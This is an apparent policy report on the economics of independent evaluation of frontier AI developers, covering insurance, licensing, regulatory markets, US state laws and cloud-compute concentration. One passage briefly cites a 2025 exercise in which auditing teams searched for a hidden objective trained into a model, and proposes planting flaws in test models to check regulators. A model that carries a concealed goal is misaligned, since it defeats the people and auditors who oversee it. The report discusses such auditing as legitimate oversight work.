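Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on public inspectors alone. The court brought in private auditors because it believed the state's own inspections had failed. The pollution board had about 20,000 plants to regulate, and 3ie describes it as understaffed. The state government was also promoting industrial growth. A government that sees its AI companies as a national asset may feel a similar pressure to be lenient with them.

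Staffing should be less of a problem in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An institute with a team of 30 could place six people at each of five developers. It would still need a wide range of skills. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health. Those experts could probably earn more at a developer. Without a legal right of entry, the institute would also depend on the developer's permission as much as METR does.

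Philanthropy frees evaluators from relying on developers' fees but makes them dependent on donors, who may have their own interests. The newsletter itbb gives the example of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. According to itbb, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic and is an observer on its board. Anthropic consistently ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI has also lowered the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Neither fact shows whether the funding has influenced the ratings, since Anthropic may simply have the best practices of the companies rated. A second rating by a group with different donors would be more informative.

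### Mandatory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay against letting developers hire their own assessors recommends mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to assess a developer before setting a premium, and would lose its own money if it missed something. As the buyer of the evaluation, it would therefore want accurate results and, like an investor who pays for forecasts, have no reason to reward leniency.

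An insurer may also want more safety than its customer does. A blog post by the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant. This also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner has little reason to count that benefit. A company that insures the whole street saves money on every house. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would have reason to fund test tasks it could use on all their models.

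Trout (2024) proposes a government-run version, in which developers would have to pay a fee based on risk for every training run above a certain size. Trout recommends calculating the fee from effective compute, a measure of the computing power that goes into a model. Such a fee would be easy to calculate, but if it depended only on compute, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of equal size, and neither could reduce its fee by commissioning a better evaluation.

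Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another version, in which developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. They might then set up a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done for professional liability. Developers understand one another's technology better than an ordinary insurer would, and each would have a financial reason to monitor the others. But each would have to let rivals examine its secrets, and after a catastrophe the mutual would have to collect a very large sum from companies that might all be in trouble at once.

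All these versions depend on someone estimating the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the controls they claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and cyber insurers still lack a reliable way to verify customers' security. The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes made by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Those mistakes are much more common than catastrophes and should be easier to price.

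Insurers can't learn from experience what to charge for covering rare catastrophes. Suppose one insurer believes that a disaster costing $100 billion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and another puts the chance at 1%. Their expected losses are $100 million and $1 billion a year. Ten years without a disaster would be 99% likely if the first insurer is right and 90% likely if the second is, so a quiet decade would barely help to decide between them. Insurers would have to rely on evaluations, and could judge their quality only slightly better than the public can. But if a developer could not legally operate without insurance, an insurer could refuse to cover it until it gave evaluators proper access. A competing insurer might offer cover on easier terms, but it would be risking its own money.

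A cap on liability weakens the insurer's reason to take care. Suppose an additional $2 million evaluation would reduce the annual chance of the $100 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%, preventing $100 million of expected harm. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the evaluation saves the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer will not buy it. The evaluation would save the insurer more than it costs only if the cap were above $2 billion.

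Removing the cap helps only up to the amount the insurer can pay. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose no more than that, even if its contract covers more. It would buy the $2 million evaluation, which would save it $10 million, but not a $50 million programme that reduced the risk by the same amount, although society would gain from both. The insurer would bear the full cost of losses well below the cap, such as those from a break-in by an AI agent, so it would have a strong reason to prevent them. Mandatory insurance is therefore more promising for moderate harms than for the worst ones.

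Catastrophe bonds could reduce the risk that an insurer cannot pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how they would work. Investors put money into a separate legal entity as collateral, the developer pays them regular interest, and a defined AI catastrophe triggers a payout from the collateral. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover. But investors can lose no more than they put in, and a large bond may have many owners. If 100 investors shared a $1 billion bond equally, the $2 million evaluation would save each of them only $10,000 in expected losses, so none would buy it alone.

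## What do licensing and mandatory-audit laws do to supply, price and quality?

Mandatory insurance would create demand for evaluations through insurers, but some legislatures have begun to regulate audits directly. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year, and California has passed two laws on who may conduct AI audits. Requiring evaluations raises demand and licensing evaluators restricts supply, so the two together can make evaluations scarce and expensive at first.

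### Demand rises at once, supply later

In a hypothetical example, evaluators can complete 20 thorough evaluations a year at $2 million each. A new law requires 30, and evaluators train enough staff to do five more each year.

| Year | Evaluations required | Capacity | Backlog at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | 10 |
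| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

Capacity catches up with yearly demand in year 3, but the backlog lasts until the end of year 5. The longest wait is about six months. If each month of delay to a new model costs the developer $50 million, it would pay far more than $2 million to go first. Fees could therefore rise several times over without reducing demand. As with a sudden rise in donations, most of the extra money would at first go to people already in the field. An evaluator that, like METR, charges nothing could not ration by price and would have to make developers wait or turn some away.

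Evaluators could also clear the queue in year 1 by spending two-thirds of the usual time on each of the 30 evaluations. This would satisfy a law that only required an evaluation to take place, and outsiders would probably not notice the difference.

### A minimum standard

Licensing is meant to prevent a decline in quality. The economist Hayne Leland set out the standard theory in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). If customers cannot tell good suppliers from bad ones, they pay all of them a price based on average quality. The best suppliers leave because they can earn more elsewhere, and average quality falls. A minimum quality standard can bring them back.

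Suppose there are three evaluators, each able to do one evaluation. Their work is worth $1 million, $2 million and $3 million to customers, and they could earn $0.5 million, $1.3 million and $2.3 million doing something else. Customers know the average quality of the evaluators in the market, but not the quality of each one.

| Rule | Who stays | Price | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | Worst and middle | $1.5m | $1.2m |
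| Licence excludes the worst | Middle and best | $2.5m | $1.4m |
| Licence excludes all but the best | Best | $3.0m | $0.7m |

The total gain is the value of the work minus what the evaluators could have earned elsewhere. Without a licence, the three evaluators would each receive $2 million, so the best one would leave and the price would fall to $1.5 million. A moderate standard raises both quality and price, and is worth having. A very strict standard gives customers the best evaluator but loses the middle one's useful work.

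Leland found that minimum standards are most likely to help when customers care a lot about quality, put little value on poor work and are not very sensitive to price, and when better quality is cheap to provide. Poor AI evaluations have little value and may do harm if they give false reassurance, which favours a standard, but high-quality evaluations are expensive. Leland's model also assumes that customers want quality, and a developer that wants a quick, favourable report may not. A licence could then do more good than in the model, because it would exclude the most lenient evaluators, but the developer could still choose the most lenient of those left.

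Leland also expected that professions allowed to set their own standards would tend to set them too high, since established members gain when fewer people can enter. Established AI evaluators would have the same reason to want a high standard, while developers could save money and trouble with a low one.

### Medical devices in Europe

The EU raised the standard for private assessors of medical devices while manufacturers still needed their approval. Manufacturers of most higher-risk devices must get a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation, that a national authority designates. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which hid its use of industrial silicone in breast implants until inspectors discovered it in 2010.

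A 2017 EU regulation set stricter rules for medical devices and made every notified body that certifies them apply for designation again. There had been roughly 80 of these bodies in the early 2010s. The first qualified under the new regulation in January 2019, and only about 20 had qualified when the main rules took effect in May 2021. The European Commission counted 36 in January 2023.

By October 2022, the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. Certification typically took more than a year. The bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 certificates by May 2024, when more than 20,000 older ones would have expired. In 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, to prevent a shortage of devices. The number of notified bodies has since reached about 50, eight years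 after the regulation passed.

Manufacturers also complained of higher fees. The regulation requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees, but a larger bill is weak evidence of scarcity because the regulation also requires more clinical evidence, and so more work on each device. Some of the delay came from manufacturers that applied late or with incomplete files.

A similar law for AI would not produce thousands of applications, because there are far fewer products to assess. But there are also far fewer assessors, and a six-month wait matters more for a model that competitors may overtake within months. A government could reduce delays by licensing evaluators first and making evaluations compulsory once enough had qualified.

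The EU regulation also limits evaluation shopping. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and if it withdraws an application before the decision, that body must tell the other notified bodies. An AI law could easily copy both rules.

### Competing to be a better regulator

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of licences in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). AI Frontiers describes their idea as the basis for the leading family of proposals for private oversight of AI. It works roughly as follows:

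1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any private regulator that falls short.

The private regulators would have a reason to invent better methods. Suppose the government requires them to find at least 95% of serious flaws. One regulator needs ten researchers to do this, while another automates part of the work and needs five. The second can charge less and win customers, and the public is just as safe. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the speed and expertise to develop such methods themselves. Private regulators could also serve developers in several countries.

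The argument fails if the government can't tell a private regulator that finds 95% of flaws from one that finds 80%, because the easiest way for regulators to cut costs is then to look less carefully. AI disasters are too rare to reveal the difference, but a government could plant flaws in test models and count how many each regulator finds. If a regulator had to find at least 18 of 20 independent flaws to keep its licence, one that finds 95% on average would pass 92% of the time, and one that finds 80% would pass 21% of the time. In an exercise Anthropic published in 2025, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so passing such a test would be necessary but not sufficient to show that a regulator reliably finds real flaws.

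*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, warns against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn to behave well enough to avoid being caught, so regulators would earn little from better methods and stop investing in them. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The recommendation is based on a mathematical model, and no country has yet run a regulatory market for frontier AI.

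### What the laws require

California has passed laws to license and register AI auditors, but neither law requires developers to hire one. Under SB 813, signed on 9 September and reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register. In Illinois, by contrast, the governor signed the country's first requirement for third-party audits of large frontier developers in July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

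A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports that part of the bill but has not endorsed all of it. Six technology companies have signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice under the AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code specifies when developers need an independent assessment.

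| Measure | Who must be assessed | Who may assess | Who chooses and pays | Independence rules, where known | Legal benefit, where known | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs, for work under that title | Developer, at market rates | Pay cannot depend on the result; no operational dependence on the client | Audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit | Law; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
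| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors | Developer | No interests that impair objectivity; no review of own work; 12-month gap for some former employees | – | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | Independent third parties | Developer arranges the audit | – | – | Law; signed 6 July 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | – | Up to five IVOs | – | – | – | Pilot |
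| FRONTIER Act | Largest developers | Independent organisation | – | – | – | Bill in Congress |
| White House accord | Signatories, voluntarily | Outside auditor | Developer | – | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories, for models with systemic risk | Qualified outside evaluators | Developer | – | Simpler way to show compliance with the AI Act | Published July 2025 |

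A cap on the number of IVOs, as in Connecticut, makes supervision easier but concentrates the market. Even a market split equally among five IVOs would exceed the US threshold for high concentration.

Under the EU code, a signatory that searches early and still cannot find a qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty. This prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. It also gives developers less reason to offer evaluators good terms, since a developer that offers poor access may attract no suitable applicants and then be allowed to go ahead without an outside evaluator.

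The laws differ in what the assessor has to judge. In Illinois, audits determine whether developers follow the safety protocols they have published, according to the law firm Akerman. If a protocol promises one short test for biological risks before each release, the developer passes once an auditor confirms that the test took place, even if a specialist would consider the test useless. A developer can therefore make its audits easier by promising less, although customers and journalists may notice when they read the protocols. Under the FRONTIER Act, the independent organisation would have to decide whether the protocols themselves reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That judgement would tell the public more, but it requires scarcer expertise and leaves more room for a lenient evaluator to win business.

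### Two kinds of auditor in California

Registration under AB 1405 is fairly easy. According to Mondaq, an auditor provides details such as its certifications, its services and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. Accountants and accounting firms in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules. All registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, and the state can remove those that break the rules. The register should open during 2027.

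The law covers audits of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Accounting firms already do similar work. A test of whether a model can help someone design a weapon would often fall outside the definition. The register may therefore attract many new suppliers of compliance audits but few people who can test a frontier model.

An IVO has to meet a higher standard. The state must consider the IVO's technical staff, methods and independence, and will set procedures for suspending it over failings such as conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets, but should normally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

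Some of the cost of becoming an IVO is sunk, because an evaluator cannot sell its designation if it leaves the market. To keep other costs down, SB 813 lets companies reuse audits already done for similar purposes. Reuse isn't automatic, Mondaq notes, because someone still has to check what the earlier audit left out. An executive order of 18 September moved the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria up from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, which gives evaluators more time to prepare before any mandate but leaves the state less time to decide what good evaluation looks like.

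That decision will be difficult. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable AI evaluation as an unsolved technical problem and finds little agreement on the main risks. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help identify standards. The engineers know the systems best, but the standards will affect their employers. Abdu and Jacobs observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI companies already play a key part in designing the evaluations that policymakers treat as neutral measurements.

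### What is an audit worth in court?

Nobody in California has to hire an IVO, so demand depends partly on what developers gain from hiring one. Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given them much more legal protection than the final law does. At first, certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version created a presumption that the certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

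If a developer faces a 10% chance of a $500 million lawsuit and a 50% chance of losing it, its expected loss is $25 million.

| Effect of the audit | Assumed chance of losing | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $25m | – |
| Complete defence | 0% | $0 | $25m |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 20% | $10m | $15m |
| Evidence only | 45% | $22.5m | $2.5m |

With these assumptions, a $2 million evaluation is barely worth buying under the final law. The saving may be even smaller if the auditor finds problems that the injured person can use in court.

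The weaker benefit, treating an audit only as evidence, would however give developers some reason to pay for quality, because a judge or jury can give more weight to a thorough audit if they can recognise one. A complete defence would be worth $25 million whether a strict or a lenient IVO issued the certificate, so every developer would want the lenient IVO.

### California's November recommendations

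In November 2026, California's government published a report recommending a new requirement for developers to have independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, with the state setting baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report, and its approach resembles a regulatory market. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

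The last two provisions would address weaknesses that a licence alone does not. An evaluator with guaranteed access would risk less by issuing an unfavourable report. A regulator that received every IVO's full findings could compare them and notice when a developer moved to a more lenient IVO, even if the public saw only redacted versions.

Under Hadfield and Clark's idea, developers hire IVOs. The report instead asks the state to consider assigning evaluations to IVOs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assignment would relieve much of that pressure, but IVOs could no longer win customers by offering cheaper or faster methods. The state would have to reward better methods itself, for example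 by giving more work to IVOs that find more planted flaws.

The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that developers pay IVOs, to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud. A 10% surcharge on a $2 million evaluation would raise $200,000. Developers would probably bear most of the surcharge on compulsory evaluations, because they could not buy fewer. But it would discourage voluntary evaluations and raise nothing from evaluators that charge no fee. Developers could also avoid some of it by paying evaluators in credits for their models, unless the law counted credits as fees.

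None of this is law yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that Governor Gavin Newsom planned an executive order in December to help agencies prepare for them. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. The new legislature meets briefly on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, when Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told KALW that a special session in December was unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Becerra has said he wants to quickly put independent verification into law.

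Other states may follow. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. If each state set its own conditions, an evaluator might need several licences to serve the same developer, which would favour large firms. States could avoid this by recognising each other's licences, but evaluators might then all apply to the state with the easiest test.

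### Standards that let buyers compare

Licences separate evaluators that qualify from those that don't, but they don't help anyone compare a three-week review with a four-month investigation by six people. Both may appear in public as an "independent evaluation", and if readers treat them alike, buyers will choose the cheaper one.

Brundage and colleagues try to solve this with four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. The levels are meant to make rigour easy to compare, so that a customer or insurer could ask for a certain level and evaluators could compete on price within it rather than by doing less. An annual audit like the one in Illinois is closer in frequency to the bottom of this scale, while the ongoing testing that California's report recommends is closer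 to the top. Brundage and colleagues find that even the best current assessments lack features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. A law that demanded the highest level now would therefore probably leave developers with no evaluator to hire.

Independence needs a common definition too. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on independence, has published one in AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Among other things, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. People involved with the Forum referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after his first essay on evaluators' ties to the industry.

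Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects first that the checklist asks only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. In his example, a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". His source is METR's own disclosures, so readers could still learn about the talks, but not from that answer.

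Other fields consider ties from further back. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months, and California's AB 1405 bars auditors from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. A longer period would exclude some of the few people who can do the work. Suppose there are 50 qualified specialists, and 20 of them left one of five developers within the past four years, four from each. If they could not assess their former employer, every developer would still have 46 to choose from. If they could not assess its competitors either, each would have only 30. Barring specialists from assessing their former employer would therefore reduce supply only slightly, while disclosure may be a better way to handle conflicts involving its competitors. Bak-Coleman himself mentions a compromise from two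 American heart associations, which let panel members discuss a recommendation that affects a competitor of a company they have ties to, but not vote on it.

His second objection is that AEF-1 forbids the developer under assessment from controlling the company that evaluates it, but does not expressly forbid the developer's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works as an embedded evaluator at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investment need not give it any. A competitor with real control would be a more serious problem, since it might want harsh findings. An explicit ban on such control would exclude few evaluators.

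Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for allowing donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A rule requiring evaluators to report their main donors' holdings would be useful, but private donors might refuse to reveal them, and evaluators that depend on only a few donors could not easily replace the money. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. A legal right of access could reduce that influence, but disclosure cannot remove it.

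## Who supplies the compute that trains frontier models, and how concentrated is the supply?

Developers also depend on a chain of outside suppliers for training compute. One company designs the chips and another manufactures them. Someone has to build a data centre and secure enough electricity for it, and a cloud provider then runs the machines and rents them out. A dozen cloud providers may all depend on the same chip designer, so counting suppliers at one stage of the chain can exaggerate how much choice a developer has.

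### Chips, factories and buildings

AI chips perform many calculations in parallel, which makes them much better at training models than the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processors (GPUs) that other companies can buy and install. The hyperscalers, the largest general cloud providers, also design their own chips, including Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), customers at the time could not buy the hyperscalers' chips and could only rent them in the designer's own cloud.

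Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use, but its share depends on whether one counts the chips that Google and Amazon keep in their own data centres. As a hypothetical example, suppose the industry makes 100 equally powerful chips, of which 75 are Nvidia's, 14 Google's, 6 Amazon's and 5 AMD's. Nvidia has 75% of all the chips, but 94% of the 80 that remain when Google's and Amazon's are excluded. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration, is about 5,900 with those chips and 8,800 without them.

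The right count depends on the buyer. A neocloud, a newer provider that mainly rents out AI chips, has to buy its chips, so it can choose only among the 80. A developer willing to rent from Google or Amazon can choose among all 100. Software narrows the choice further, because programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, run only on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia estimated in 2023 that four million developers used CUDA.

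Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia and AMD both outsource production to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also makes Google's and Amazon's AI chips. A new chip designer therefore gives developers another option, but it may not give them more compute. If TSMC's factories are full, every chip it makes for the new designer replaces one it would have made for another customer.

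Data centres are harder to count because their usefulness for a large training run depends on whether a single site can hold the whole cluster. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts. Ten data centres with 15 megawatts each have the same total power, but a developer could not easily use them for one run because the chips must stay synchronized. A provider's share of a country's data-centre capacity is therefore a poor measure of its ability to host a large training run.

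The layer with the worst shortage can also change. According to the FTC, Amazon told investors in October 2024 that its AI capacity was limited mainly by a lack of chips. A provider that is short of either chips or power has little compute to offer, even if it has plenty of the other.

### How concentrated is the cloud market?

Cloud operation has the best statistics. Synergy Research Group estimates each provider's share of what businesses worldwide spend on cloud infrastructure. In the first quarter of 2026, AWS had 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Those three shares contribute this much to the HHI:

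28² + 21² + 14² = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421

The other providers share the remaining 37%. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. If none is larger than Google, they add at most 473, which happens when two have 14% each and a third has 9%. The index is therefore between 1,421 and 1,894, a range that includes the 1,800 threshold US authorities use for a highly concentrated market.

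It is probably on the lower side. The index can exceed 1,800 only if some fourth provider has more than 10% of the market, and Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* describes the second tier as significantly smaller than the big three. By the second quarter of 2026, Google had gained a point and Microsoft had lost one, which hardly changes the result. (CRN also gives the three a combined 67% for that quarter, but its individual shares add up to 63%.)

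Supply looks more concentrated in Europe. The CMA measured shares across the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024 and published them as ranges. It separated infrastructure services (raw processing, storage and networking) from platform services, which customers use to build and run their own applications.

| Market | AWS | Microsoft | Google | Possible HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, all cloud infrastructure, early 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 1,421 to 1,894 |
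| UK and EEA, infrastructure services, 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 1,825 to 3,400 |
| UK and EEA, platform services, 2024 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% | 525 to 1,800 |

European infrastructure services exceed the American threshold even with the lowest values in each range, while platform services do not exceed it even with the highest values. Training compute is an infrastructure service, so the middle row is the closest match, although that row covers far more than AI chips.

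### The market a developer actually buys in

A developer that needs 10,000 chips for 90 days can't use most of what these figures measure. They include spending on hosting a supermarket's website and storing a hospital's records. They also leave out much of the compute that trains frontier models, because they count only what outside customers spend. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres.

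The CMA's findings are a good reason to treat training as a separate market. It found that cloud services based on AI chips are not a substitute for ordinary cloud services, and that few customers use them, mainly developers of AI models. This was its explanation for why AI had not yet changed competition in the wider cloud market.

A useful definition of the training-compute market would cover only clusters of thousands of AI chips on a fast network that an outside developer can reserve for months at a time. Published revenue figures don't isolate this market, because providers also earn money from the same chips when customers run finished models on them. Synergy's category of generative AI cloud services, which grew 165% in a year according to CRN, also covers much more than training.

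The ranking of suppliers could be quite different in the narrower market for renting AI chips. CoreWeave, a neocloud, was earning more than $1.5 billion a quarter by the end of 2025, up from almost nothing two years earlier, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. That was about 1.3% of world cloud spending. If we assume, for illustration, that AI chip rental made up a tenth of that spending and all of CoreWeave's revenue, CoreWeave would have had about 13% of the rental market.

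In July 2025, the CMA judged that Microsoft, AWS and Google were all strong in AI computing and that other providers were significantly weaker. CoreWeave's growth since then is a reason to check again, but it doesn't refute the CMA's judgement, because a company can grow very quickly and still be much smaller than the leaders.

Even accurate revenue shares would not show what a developer can rent today. Suppose one provider has 60,000 chips, of which 58,000 are booked for years, and another has 40,000, of which 20,000 are free. The first has 60% of the chips but only 9% of those available. In its wider inquiry, the CMA looked at providers' capacity and their shares of new customers as well as their revenue. An inquiry into training compute would need the same information for large clusters.

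Compute that developers own can help a rival that needs a cluster only if the owners would rent it out. If a higher price would persuade Google to delay one of its own projects and rent out the chips it uses for Gemini, those chips limit what other providers can charge. It is unknown how much of this compute Google or any other owner would release, and at what price.

### The CMA's inquiry

The CMA's inquiry is still the most detailed investigation of cloud profits. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, studied the market for a year and referred it to the CMA in October 2023. Four members of the CMA's panel led the inquiry. They demanded financial data and internal documents from the providers, commissioned a market survey, held hearings and consulted on provisional findings in January 2025 before deciding in July.

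The main test of market power was whether the two largest providers earned more than investors would need to keep their money in the business. If they did so for years, new competitors should have been attracted and should have driven the profits down. The CMA measured the return on capital employed:

Return = operating profit / capital employed

It compared this with the cost of capital, which is the return investors require for the risk they take. CMA's *Appendix E* starts with the return on an almost riskless asset and adds a premium for the risk of shares:

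Kₑ = R_f + β × (R_m − R_f)

Here Kₑ is the return shareholders require, R_f is the riskless return, R_m is the return on the stock market, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with that market. For its low estimate, the CMA used a riskless return of 0.2%, a market premium of 6% and a β of 1, which gives 6.2% after inflation. Adding 2% inflation and allowing for 15% tax raises this to about 10%. Less favourable assumptions give about 14%.

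AWS earned well above that, with a return of between 28% and 37% a year from 2020 to 2024 on one measure. The most cautious measure ignores everything AWS owed to its suppliers and so overstates its capital, and it still puts the return between 23% and 29%. Microsoft's Azure returned more than 20% for three years in a row, and the wider Microsoft division that includes Azure returned more than 45% throughout.

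AWS made an operating profit of $40 billion in 2024. A cautious estimate of a 26% return on capital implies that it used about $154 billion of capital. Investors who required a 14% return would have needed a profit of roughly $22 billion, about $18 billion less than AWS made. These figures cover every kind of cloud service, and they are worldwide because the providers don't track their profits by country.

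Amazon and Microsoft both rejected the CMA's findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*. During the inquiry, both had argued that the CMA's estimate of the cost of capital was too low. The two companies together make up about a tenth of the S&P 500, the index the CMA used to represent the market. Microsoft argued that this biases β downwards, because the companies' shares partly move the index they are compared with. AWS wanted the CMA to use Amazon's own β and tax rate, a higher inflation figure, and returns on American shares, which have historically been higher than those on British shares.

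These objections make little difference to the result. When the CMA recalculated the cost of capital with company-specific and more recent data, the top of its range rose from about 14% to 14.6% for AWS and 14.2% for Microsoft, still below the 23% return. AWS's own proposed range is confidential, but the CMA says AWS's return would have exceeded it in each of the last ten years.

A stronger defence is that high returns reward companies that took a large risk early. When AWS began selling cloud services in 2006, it was unclear whether anyone would want them, and average returns would be lower if they included the companies that tried and failed. The CMA was able to extend its analysis of AWS back ten years, but not to the start. Google's cloud business, which began around 2008, as Microsoft's did, made losses until 2023. Those losses are consistent with both explanations, since a third competitor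 may lose money for years because the business is risky or because the two leaders are hard to catch.

UK customers spent £10.5 billion in 2024, and the CMA noted that if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, they paid about £500 million too much. The CMA assumed the 5% for illustration and did not calculate the actual overpayment, so the £500 million is not an estimate of harm. The CMA also found that prices had risen for some services and fallen for others.

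It traced the weak competition to three causes: concentration and barriers to entry, obstacles to switching provider, and the terms on which Microsoft licenses its software to customers of rival clouds. The licensing complaint concerns products such as Windows Server, SQL Server and Microsoft's office software, so it hardly matters to a developer training a model, though it matters a great deal to an insurance company that wants to move its databases.

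The profit figures should be read with the same caution. Microsoft's figures suggest that AI services earned lower margins than the rest of Azure, and the CMA expected that returns for 2023 and 2024 would have been higher without them. Developers may therefore have been getting a better deal than other customers. Alternatively, Microsoft may have been investing early in AI capacity that would become very profitable later, in which case a few years of low margins would be weak evidence about its market power.

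Accounting assumptions make AI profits even harder to judge. In January 2023, Google raised its estimate of how long its servers last from four years to six. Suppose a cluster costs $1.2 billion and earns $400 million a year before depreciation. If the provider spreads the cost over six years, depreciation is $200 million a year and profit is $200 million, but if it spreads the cost over four years, depreciation is $300 million and profit is $100 million. If AI chips become outdated faster than the accounts assume, a provider can report a healthy return for several years on a cluster that never recovers its cost.

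### Clouds that own part of their customers

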